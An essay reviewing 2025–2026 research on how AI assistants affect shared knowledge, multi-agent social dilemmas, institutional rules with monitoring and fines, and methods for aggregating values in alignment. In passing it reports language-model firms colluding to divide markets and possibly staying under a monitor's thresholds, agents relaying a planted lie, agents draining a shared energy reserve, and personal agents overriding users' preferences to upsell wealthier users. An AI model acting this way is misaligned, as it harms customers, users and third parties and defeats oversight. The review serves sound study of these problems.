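People seem to have kept asking for help on Reddit after ChatGPT's release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice with 90 about hobbies. In the six months after the release, posts to the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

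They also ran the same test on 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found differences as large as the effects reported in earlier studies. Some of those effects may therefore reflect older trends. This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 25% for Stack Overflow, but a fall to 969 questions is too large for older trends to explain.

It is harder to tell whether the knowledge has vanished or moved. Stack Overflow's head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), says that predictions of the site's death mistake a change in how people get knowledge for its disappearance. Programmers may now work out the same problems in private chats or company documents. If an AI company trains on those chats, other users of its assistant may benefit. But outsiders can't read the chats, correct them or notice that they are out of date.

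Kallel and El Louadi suggest a test. If the public stock is running down, AI advice that draws on it should eventually get worse. Coding assistants have instead improved greatly while posting on Stack Overflow has fallen sharply. This counts against the idea that assistants depend on a steady supply of public questions, at least in programming, where they can also learn by running code and checking the result. It is a less direct test of the original model, in which the accuracy of advice is fixed and people lose the general knowledge they need to use it.

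### People who would keep learning

People in Acemoglu and colleagues' model live for one period and learn only for an immediate reward, whereas real people expect to use their skills again. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models people who value their own future skills but ignore how those skills benefit others, such as by helping to catch AI's mistakes or train the next generation. They would therefore learn more than people in the first model, but less than would be best for everyone.

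Many people also learn because they enjoy it or because their profession expects it. Kallel and El Louadi argue that doctors and engineers won't abandon their training just because AI gives good answers, since their licences and reputations depend on that training. How much people reduce their effort to learn when AI gives good answers probably varies widely between fields, so some fields could lose much of their general knowledge while others lose hardly any.

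In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike, with no teachers or elders whose main purpose is to pass on what they know. Such people don't stop teaching because a novice has found an easier way to get an answer. Robbins points out that their contribution would add a constant, c, to the general knowledge produced in each period:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + Ie + c) + d

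General knowledge can then never fall to zero, and even a small contribution makes a large difference. With the earlier settings and very accurate advice (a = 10), the results are:

| Knowledge from other sources (c) | As a share of what people added before AI | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.67 |
| 1.9 | 100% | 0.94 |

When c is 0.1, people do about as well as they did without AI. They would do better with less accurate advice, with a payoff of 0.78 at an accuracy of 1.5.

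This is a strong objection to the prediction of complete collapse, as long as the elders keep teaching. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors, in which those with the highest reputations were disproportionately likely to leave. Those who left may be teaching elsewhere, but knowledge is hard to pass on when few people ask for it.

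### Discoveries made by AI

The constant c can also stand for new knowledge that AI produces. Kallel and El Louadi say the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI produces none. Their counterexample is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. The case against this assumption has since become stronger. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the work, which includes a computer-checked version of the proof.

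Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated this objection. In an extension of their model, AI generates "synthetic data" that adds a fixed amount to general knowledge in every period, just as c does. They prove that the stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still makes it smaller. They conclude that their main results hold as long as synthetic data can't fully replace what people learn.

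Capping the accuracy of advice protects the stock of knowledge, but doesn't necessarily improve people's welfare. With c at 1.9, raising accuracy from 0 to 10 reduces the long-run chance of getting the general part right from 97% to 94%. But the payoff rises from 0.68 to 0.94, because the benefit of the advice far outweighs the small loss of knowledge. If AI discovers as much as people used to, a cap would do harm.

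The extension also keeps c fixed as advice improves, although the same technical progress may increase c. For example, a system that gives better medical advice might also find better treatments. On the other hand, the extension assumes that everyone can use AI's discoveries immediately, without any effort to understand them, which is unrealistic for a long proof in advanced mathematics.

How much AI can add probably depends on how easily someone can check its work. Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to be most useful in areas such as games and formal proofs, where a computer can confirm that an answer is right, and less useful where checking is slow or expensive. To learn whether a drug works in ordinary practice, or how a council really responds to noise complaints, somebody has to observe what happens and tell other people.

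## When assistants act for users whose interests conflict

When a person stops sharing what they learn, the effect on other people is slow and indirect, but an agent can affect them immediately if it competes for something their agents are also trying to get.

Suppose 100 people use the same clinic, and each has an agent that can send it an extra request for an earlier appointment. Each request benefits the agent's user by 3 units, but it also takes up staff time, which makes every patient, including that user, 0.05 units worse off. Sending a request therefore leaves the user 2.95 units better off, whatever the other agents do. But if all 100 agents send one, each patient gains 3 units and loses 5, ending up 2 units worse off than if no agent had sent one.

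| Agents that send a request | Result for each patient whose agent sends | Result for each other patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.95 | −0.05 |
| 50 | +0.50 | −2.50 |
| 60 | 0 | −3.00 |
| 100 | −2.00 | – |

Every agent here serves its user faithfully. Asking users for approval wouldn't help, because a patient whose agent held back while the other 99 sent requests would lose 4.95 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a *social dilemma*. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case by comparing the Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action, with the social optimum, which has the highest total payoff. In a dilemma the equilibrium has the lower total, and at the clinic the gap is 200 units.

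Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine rival booking systems that make phantom reservations for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables stand empty. Similarly, some small code-hosting websites have already gone down when AI companies' crawlers competed to download training data from them.

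### Hundreds of agents in three games

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested language models in three kinds of dilemma, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it. Contributions double in value, and all the players share them equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the players contribute. Players who don't contribute keep an extra unit.
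- In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, either lightly or heavily. If everyone harvests heavily in the same round, the stock is gone for good.

The players were anonymous, could not communicate, and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies in plain words, telling them to be group-minded or selfish. Each model then turned each of its strategies into a program. The resulting 9,216 programs played in groups of up to 256.

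The same instruction led to different strategies from different models. In a four-player public goods game, the typical group-minded programs from Claude and GPT came closest to cooperating if at least one other player had just done so, while Gemini's came closest to cooperating only if all three had. Yet groups made up only of Gemini's selfish programs still did well in that game, while those made up of GPT's got almost the worst possible result.

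Willis and colleagues then simulated competition among 512 users. Users could copy another user's choice of model and attitude, and were more likely to do so if that user's agent had earned more. The table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
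|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Large groups did badly partly because each player gets back so little of what they give. In the public goods game, players get back 0.5 units for each unit they contribute in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then do so well that other users copy them.

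These results depend on how strongly earnings influence copying, although larger groups carried the greater risk at every strength the researchers tried. The simulated users also knew how well others were doing and could switch freely, while real users may stay with a familiar brand or find switching a nuisance. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of what could go wrong, not as a forecast.

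### Draining a shared reserve

The programs in those games had fixed strategies. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which models made a new decision in every round. Four copies of one model each managed a household that had spare electricity by day and too little at night. A household could store its surplus, give some to a shared reserve, cut its own use or draw on the reserve. Together, the households were 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short each night. The reserve refilled fastest when half full, much as a fish stock does, and the researchers varied how fast it refilled.

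Each agent had instructions to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but no instruction to protect it. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the run would end after 24 rounds. The experiment used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 in a total of 180 runs.

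All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could replace at least 11 kWh a round. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. The households then had to rely on the grid, and more than 93% of their grid use came in the second half of the run.

If each household had done without about 0.46 kWh a night, less than 5% of its needs, demand would have matched what a healthy reserve could replace. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested households would do. They would preserve the reserve if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now, but would run it down at 90%, much as the models did.

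The energy problem differs from the one at the clinic because an agent that cared only about its own household could have helped to keep the reserve going if it had planned well. The models behaved as if they were impatient, though they may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled or failed to coordinate. Giving them more time to reason reduced Gemini's overuse by more than three-quarters but made no significant difference to GPT's or Grok's. At the clinic, better reasoning would only confirm that sending the request benefits the user.

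### How far personal agents resemble the players

Personal agents such as Muse and dots also serve separate users who share clinics, restaurants and websites, and they act too often for users to consider how every step affects strangers. But the agents can write to each other, and a clinic can identify its patients and limit how many requests each patient makes. The players in both studies also used small, cheap models, and stronger models may plan better.

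Another difference is that one company may run many of the agents. If it serves 40 of the 100 patients, an extra request benefits one of them by 3 and harms the 40 by a total of 2, so its users gain overall. Once it serves more than 60, each extra request harms its users more than it helps them. A very large provider would therefore have a reason to limit its agents' requests, while a small rival could attract users by offering agents without that limit.

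In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to daily use. They asked OpenClaw, an existing personal agent, to arrange meetings between a professor and several students or teaching assistants. All the agents were honest, and each could see its own user's calendar.

The agents often failed to arrange meetings even though their users mostly wanted the same thing, so the failures came from poor coordination, before any serious conflict of interest arose. When the professor's agent handled each conversation separately, it arranged a group meeting with seven assistants in 20% of runs if every agent used GPT-5.4. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the professor's agent, it never succeeded. Letting that agent see all its conversations together raised its success rate to 90%. Even a meeting between one student and the professor took an average of 162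 messages in the all-GPT version, because the agents kept thanking and acknowledging each other.

### Agents that hold back

Developers could train agents to consider the group, or instruct them to do so by default. One agent's disposition can matter a good deal. In a simulation in *Social Priors* (2026), five agents fished a shared lake, and replacing one with a more prosocial or antisocial agent changed the group's outcome.

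However, users may not keep such an agent. A patient whose agent holds back can see other people getting earlier appointments. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that the agreeableness and openness that suit a general assistant make it predictable and easy to exploit when it negotiates for someone. It proposes training models to be more strategic, which any one user could reasonably want.

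Users would abandon cooperative agents faster if they could tell that tougher ones do better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of selling an item, or on what sellers received after adjusting for higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining didn't pay less either. This was a friendly market among colleagues, so aggressive bargaining may work better elsewhere. But the results suggest that users could feel less pressure to switch than in a simulation where they can compare earnings.

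Cooperation between agents can also hurt people outside the group. For example, two companies' pricing agents could cooperate to keep prices high, which would harm customers. An agent that is generally willing to cooperate would need some way to recognise when benefiting its partners would harm someone else.

### Shared protocols

Existing protocols for communication between agents, such as A2A, mainly provide a connection. Chugh and colleagues propose adding five layers:

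1. Identities that nobody can forge, so that an agent can check whom another agent represents.
2. Reliable group messages that reach everyone in the same order.
3. Personal firewalls, which check incoming messages before the agent acts on them.
4. Shared norms or formal contracts that settle who may speak next, how many people must agree and when the conversation is over.
5. Institutions that keep records, investigate misconduct and impose consequences.

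Such rules could stop the endless acknowledgements and help agents settle on one time for a meeting. They are less useful against lies, because a signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. Chugh and colleagues had one user's agent falsely tell another that an existing commitment had been cancelled. When all the agents used GPT-5.4, the trick worked every time. The models refused direct requests to lie, but passed on a false statement if their own user had presented it as fact.

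A protocol doesn't remove the temptation to make extra requests at the clinic either, since those requests can be honest, signed and correctly formatted. Someone also has to write the norms, and Chugh and colleagues leave open who should govern the system.

### Rules with monitoring and penalties

Pierucci and colleagues' proposal, which they call Institutional AI, changes what pays. If an agent breaks a rule, the institution subtracts a penalty S from its payoff:

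payoff under the rule = original payoff − S

If S is larger than the most an agent can gain by breaking the rule, no agent benefits from being the only one to break it. At the clinic, a penalty above 2.95 would be enough if staff caught every extra request. If they caught one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 11.80.

The rules are written as a public *governance graph*. Its points are an agent's possible standings, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and its links show what moves an agent from one standing to another. One program checks observable behaviour for violations, another applies the penalties, and a permanent log records both. Pierucci and colleagues argue that the graph is easier to verify than the agents. Checking how 100 agents interact in pairs means examining 4,950 pairs, whereas the same graph can govern any number of agents, although someone must still monitor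 each agent.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested the idea on two simulated firms run by language models. In each round the firms decided how much to make of two products. They could raise prices by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on one product. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions:

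| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Written ban on collusion in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Monitoring, warnings and fines | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The institution issued 427 fines, each taking between 35% and 100% of a round's profits, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the firms had not simply learned to comply.

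This is good evidence that consequences can work where instructions fail, but the test had only two firms, and the researchers knew in advance what misconduct was possible. The monitoring program also watched for the same signs of market division that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could have improved their score by staying below the program's thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this.

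A penalty can also deter requests that ought to be made. Suppose a patient's condition gets worse, so that an earlier appointment is worth 20 to her. Her request costs all the patients together only 5, but a large fine would deter it. The clinic could instead charge every sender 4.95, the cost of a request to the other 99 patients. This charge would deter requests worth 3 but not hers. But a poor patient with an urgent need might not be able to pay it.

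Some dilemmas have several stable outcomes, and a penalty doesn't determine which is fair. In the collective risk game, any half of the players can prevent the disaster by contributing, but those who contribute receive 2 units while the others receive 3. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people resist or get around arrangements they regard as illegitimate, so a rule about who contributes needs people's acceptance as well as enforcement.

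### Bargaining between agents

Agents might also settle conflicts that people now leave alone because talking takes too much trouble. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a quiet Sunday morning is worth 10 to the woman with the noisy neighbour, and an early start is worth 4 to him. If he agreed to start later in return for a payment or favour worth between 4 and 10, both would be better off, with a joint gain of 6. But if avoiding the time and awkwardness of negotiating is worth 4 to each of them, they won't bother, because the combined 8 exceeds the gain. If agents cut that to 0.5 each, a gain of 5 remains.

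In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier makes the hopeful case for a society that uses agents in this way. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisages agents as faithful representatives that can negotiate cheaply and verify what others tell them. One possible use is in copyright. Jurcys and Fenwick, in *Copyright and Agentic Governance*, describe agents that would negotiate access, credit and payment for creative works, but warn that such agents could also collude or come into conflict.

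Easy negotiation works best when few people are involved and each can check that the others keep their word. The woman, for example, will hear whether the saw starts at eight. But if all 100 patients agreed to send no extra requests, any one of them could gain 2.95 by breaking the agreement, so the clinic would still need monitoring and penalties. Agents may also bluff. If the man's agent insists that an early start is worth 12 to him, the deal may fall through even though both people would have gained from it.

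The result also depends on who has the right to begin with. If she is entitled to quiet, the saw stays off because an early start isn't worth what he would have to pay her for permission. If he is entitled to make noise, it stays off only because she pays him, and someone with no money would have to put up with the noise.

An agent can also affect people who never agreed to use it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) discusses a dispute between the messaging platform WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. An agent that reads its user's messages and drafts replies also handles information from the user's friends, who have not given it permission.

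### Who would lack a good agent

*The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents in markets, predicts that results will depend partly on how capable each agent is. Project Deal shows how this might work. In two of its four markets, Anthropic secretly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, then its most powerful model, and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

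People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger agent did, and of 28 people who had Haiku in one market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. People who can't tell that their agent is weak have little reason to look for a better one. However, the participants were all volunteers from one company, and some may have cared more about what they got than about a few dollars.

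Paying for a better agent doesn't guarantee that it will act in the user's interests either. In 325,000 experiments with 13 models, *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) found that personal agents changed their recommendations based on how wealthy they inferred the user to be. In most cases they overrode the user's preferences and steered wealthier people towards more expensive products.

People with no agent could lose the most. If only 50 of the clinic's patients have agents, and all 50 agents send a request, each of those patients gains 0.5 and each of the others loses 2.5. The patients with agents then have no reason to want a rule against extra requests, because they no longer face the dilemma.

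## The case for aligning institutions as well as assistants

At the clinic, patients with agents and patients without them would want different rules, and somebody has to choose between those rules. A developer can't avoid that choice by training one model on everyone's stated preferences, which is roughly how assistants already get their defaults, because the result depends on how the developer combines those preferences. They may also leave out some of what people value collectively.

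### What a majority can hide

Suppose 100 people compare two ways an assistant could behave, A and B. Sixty of them mildly prefer A, which gives each of them 1 unit of benefit, and the other forty strongly prefer B, which gives each of them 3 units. Nobody benefits from the option they like less. If everyone picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons, although it produces only 60 units of benefit and B would produce 120.

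Each comparison shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the usual training method as serving a single "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. The paper measures the loss as *distortion*, the average benefit people could have had divided by the average they get. In the example it is 120/60, or 2.

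People's inconsistency can reduce this loss. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B, while someone who badly wants B will hardly ever pick A. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person picks their favourite is 1/(1 + e^(−cd)), where d is how much more it is worth to them and c is how consistently they choose:

| Consistency (c) | Mild group picks A | Strong group picks B | Comparisons that A wins |
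|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 45% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 46% |
| 2 | 88% | over 99% | 53% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In the first two rows B wins, because so many of the mild majority pick it by chance.

Chance can't recover all the missing information, though. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below about c/2, with benefits measured on a scale from 0 to 1, because two populations with different needs can make the same choices. At c = 10, people could get a fifth of the benefit available. The usual method's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and it can be far worse when the developer keeps the assistant close to the original model.

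An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the c/2 limit by finding a mix of answers that wins at least half its comparisons against any other mix. With only two options, it would also follow the majority. All these figures are for the least favourable populations, and results for typical populations may be much better.

The developer could ask people how strongly they feel, but that invites exaggeration. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) proves that when people's choices reveal the strength of their preferences, anyone can pull the model further towards their own wishes by exaggerating that strength. So the developer would struggle to learn that B does 120 units of good, even if everyone agreed that adding up benefits was the right way to decide.

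### Who gains and who loses

Wojtowicz and colleagues also worked out how pooled training spreads gains and losses among people. They assume that each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and that the training questions resemble the ones people later ask. Under these assumptions, pooled training has the same average effect on each person as picking a rater at random for every question and following that rater's choice.

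In the example, the assistant would do A 60% of the time. The table compares this with other rules, and measures each person's gain or loss against tossing a coin between A and B:

| Rule | How often A | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 60% | +0.1 | −0.3 | −6 |
| Always A | 100% | +0.5 | −1.5 | −30 |
| Always B | 0% | −0.5 | +1.5 | +30 |
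| Most good, if nobody may lose more than 0.2 | 30% | −0.2 | +0.6 | +12 |
| Most good, if nobody may lose anything | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pooled training does worse here than the coin flip. Training harder for high scores would move the assistant towards "always A", just as it can turn a 55% preference for agreement into an assistant that agrees 98% of the time. "Always B" does the most good but leaves 60 people worse off. Limiting each person's loss protects them, but protecting them completely eliminates the gain.

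The researchers then applied these rules to real choices, including those of 2,387 people who had each compared at least 20 pairs of AI answers. Pooled training and the rule that maximised total benefit would each leave some of these people worse off than random choices would. Limiting individual losses prevented this but lowered the average benefit, and almost all of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

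Another rule in the paper lets a person bear a loss when the gain to society is large enough. Under "always B", each of the 60 loses 0.5 while the average person gains 0.3. The 60 would accept this if they gave at least 62.5% of the weight to the average gain and the rest to their own loss. How public-spirited people ought to be is a moral question that preference data cannot answer.

All these sums count only how much each person likes the assistant's answers. Residents who compare two letters about a noisy saw show which letter they prefer, but nobody has asked them whether they prefer a street where neighbours talk or one where they send each other letters. They may care a great deal about the kind of street they live on, and even let it affect their choice, but a single pair of letters gives them little reason to think of it.

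### From a user's wish to quarterly revenue

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning each AI system with its user or operator can't guarantee good results for society. The "stack" runs from users, through assistants and the companies that provide them, up to markets and governments. An assistant can do exactly what its company intends while the company's aims conflict with everyone else's. The paper therefore proposes simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value, and gives three main reasons why they are misaligned today.

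Values become distorted as they pass from users to platforms, companies and investors. A user wants meaningful connection, the platform records engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each measure is a plausible proxy for what came before it, but revenue doesn't show whether a user has formed a friendship or a compulsion. Meta's work on AI characters, which aims to increase engagement, fits this pattern well. The distortion is probably smaller where customers can check the result, as when a business pays for working software.

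Shared goals can also go unstated. In Edelman and colleagues' example, political pressure makes schools concentrate on test scores. Parents and voters then argue about how to raise the scores, and hardly anyone proposes that schools aim to produce creative or well-rounded citizens. Something similar may have happened with Stack Overflow. Each programmer chose faster help, and nobody asked them to decide together whether to give up a public stock of answers.

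Finally, correction is slow, because laws and elections take years while AI products change within weeks. Correction can be faster when everyone can see the fault, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but a gradual loss of shared knowledge is much harder to notice.

Edelman and colleagues blame these failures partly on the way economists and engineers represent values. That alone wouldn't explain Meta's case well, because companies usually pursue engagement for the money, and a richer description of friendship wouldn't change their income.

 

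They therefore also propose changing what companies get paid for. *Market intermediaries* would be AI agents that bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay providers according to how much those users benefit, judged by the users' own values.

Suppose 100 people try an assistant that costs $20 a month. A more flattering version raises the number who renew from 80 to 90, but lowers the number who say three months later that it helped them from 56 to 45. With ordinary subscriptions, monthly income rises from $1,600 to $1,800. If an intermediary instead paid the company $5 for each renewal and $15 for each person who reported being helped, income would fall from $1,240 to $1,125, and the company would have a reason to drop the flattering version. But these payments would depend on users' own reports, and the company might find it cheaper to make users feel helped than to help them.

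### Preferences without reasons, principles without structure

A preference ordering records only how someone ranks options. Edelman and colleagues object that it mixes values with every other influence on a choice. Someone who puts work before family looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices made under addiction, or by asking what people would want with full information. But somebody has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and they can't work that out from the ranking.

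A ranking also leaves out reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the difference looks like one of taste. If they explained their reasons, one group might say that free speech helps people find the truth and the other that abuse drives people out of the discussion, and they might then agree on a rule that meets both concerns. Rankings from before and after the abolition of slavery would show that preferences had changed, but not that the change was an improvement.

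The usual alternative is to write values down in ordinary language, as in an AI constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. If the assistant's instructions are to "be helpful", it could reasonably give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas behind them. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong might make it refuse all medical questions. People can also write slogans into such a text as easily as values. X, for example, instructed Grok to offer "based" insights, which tilted its comments on posts about abortion.

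The case against plain text seems weaker than the case against rankings. A capable model can often work out how to respond to the exam request, and a written principle can include the reasons behind it. The remedy Edelman and colleagues prefer also uses a lot of text.

They call it *thick models of value*, a name for any method that limits what can count as a value or a norm without choosing the values themselves. They compare this to grammar, which constrains sentences but leaves people free to say what they like. A method could do it in several ways:

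- It could accept only criteria that a person considers part of living well, which would rule out mere means such as getting rich.
- It could require a link to real life, so that a norm counts only if a community accepts or practises it.
- It could test whether a norm does its job, such as letting people with different interests live together on terms they can justify to each other.
- It could require a new value to improve on an old one by correcting an omission or reconciling two values that conflict.

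On the street with the saw, "ask the neighbours before you start" might pass the last test, because it takes account of both "keep Sundays quiet" and "let people get on with their work".

### Building a moral graph

The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried it with 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report from the group behind the method. It worked like this:

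1. Each participant chose a difficult message to ChatGPT. The options were a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and a question about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If someone offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to.
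3. The system turned the answers into a *values card*, with a title and a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit.
4. GPT-4 wrote stories about someone moving from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it with other concerns.
5. When a majority agreed, the system drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The values and arrows together make up the *moral graph*.

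The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. A value scores well if arrows lead to it from other values that score well.

Suppose 50 people think it wiser to listen to the girl than to give her rules, and 20 think it wiser to help her find a mentor than only to listen. Listening wins a count of votes by 50 to 20. If each judgement is drawn as an arrow towards the wiser option, standard PageRank gives the mentor 47% of the total score, listening 34% and rules 18%, because it passes the support for listening on to the mentor. In the trial, a value from someone with relevant experience of considering an abortion rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes.

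About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't won. Three-quarters gained respect for the other participants. People who began with slogans were as likely as anyone else to say their values card expressed what they cared about. These results are encouraging for such divisive subjects, though people may rate a thoughtful interview highly whatever happens to their answers afterwards.

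The judgements of wisdom are harder to trust. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and participants then judged whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. They report that participants endorsed values from other scenarios about as often as values from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). They take this to suggest that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that many of the cards were too general to fit any case closely.

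The trial also concerned what a chatbot should consider in its answers, and the researchers left training a model on the graph to future work. A company could use a moral graph to learn what its users think is wise, but it would still earn its money in the same way.

### Other targets for alignment

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) doubt that developers should gather people's values when those values fall below certain standards. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2–14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that roughly 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. An assistant that faithfully represented those adults would endorse hitting children. A fair procedure wouldn't prevent this if enough participants held such views.

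Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed floor instead. Developers would train every assistant to be as competent as possible within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Above that floor, assistants could adapt to different cultures, for instance in how much they expect people to rely on family in old age. Kazeev and Phan accept that their floor comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each part can be tested against something other than public opinion. For example, facts can show that an answer is inaccurate, whatever the majority believes.

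They make honesty a strict limit because an assistant trained only on outcomes would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. This limit would be a good safeguard for any assistant that tries to serve reflective values, but it does much less to protect collective ones. A letter can be accurate, honest, lawful and effective and still leave the street worse off, and in the model of knowledge collapse, more competent advice causes the harm.

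In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious target, human flourishing. They compare today's work on AI safety to psychology when it mainly studied illness. They want assistants to support health, meaning, character and close relationships as well as avoid harm. Users and communities would define flourishing for themselves, and many separate bodies would oversee the systems, to prevent an official version of the good life. A user could authorise an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals, but experts could not impose those goals on her.

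This suits the woman who asks her assistant to delay her angry letters. It helps less if her idea of flourishing includes winning the quarrel and her neighbour's includes an early start. The people on the street could agree on shared terms, but someone would first have to decide who counts as a member of the group and how its members make decisions.

Perhaps people want different things, and developers should supply them within legal and ethical limits, as Kirk and colleagues suggested. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examined short instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an ideal AI. Nearly half (49%) asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter requested. Even they wanted different things, such as sources, expert opinion or unpopular views. People also disagreed about whether an AI should seem human and how strict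 its safeguards should be.

The percentages are rough because the participants all wrote in English, usually only a few sentences, and the two human coders agreed only moderately about which values the answers contained. They still give good reason to doubt that one pooled model could satisfy everyone. However, even if each patient has the assistant they want, patients will still compete for the same appointments.

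Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that no choice of target could fully solve alignment. People's values conflict and change, partly because of AI itself. No general procedure can establish that every sufficiently complex system will meet its target in all conditions, although developers can still verify narrower properties. Aligning the parts of a system also doesn't guarantee that the whole is aligned. Assistants that each behave well can cause harm as a group, and even a group that behaves well can cause harm when it interacts with other institutions.

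Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. As the paper acknowledges, nobody had shown that the single agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The argument also counts against full-stack alignment, if that means completing one layer after another until the stack is safe. Großmann would put more effort into monitoring AI's effects, keeping people accountable and helping institutions adapt. Edelman and colleagues could accept much of this.

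### Three claims that need different evidence

People who argue for institutional alignment may mean that aligning individual assistants is not enough, that someone should evaluate institutions, or that AI developers should reshape them. A person could accept the first two claims and reject the third.

One sound counterexample is enough to show that individual alignment is insufficient, and the clinic example provides one. Because the example is invented, it can't show how often such dilemmas arise or how much harm they do. The claim also depends on what "alignment" means. On Gabriel and colleagues' account, an agent that disproportionately favours its user over society is already misaligned, so the fault would lie with the agents. But retraining a single agent to hold back would put its own patient at a disadvantage, so a rule for all the agents would work better under any definition.

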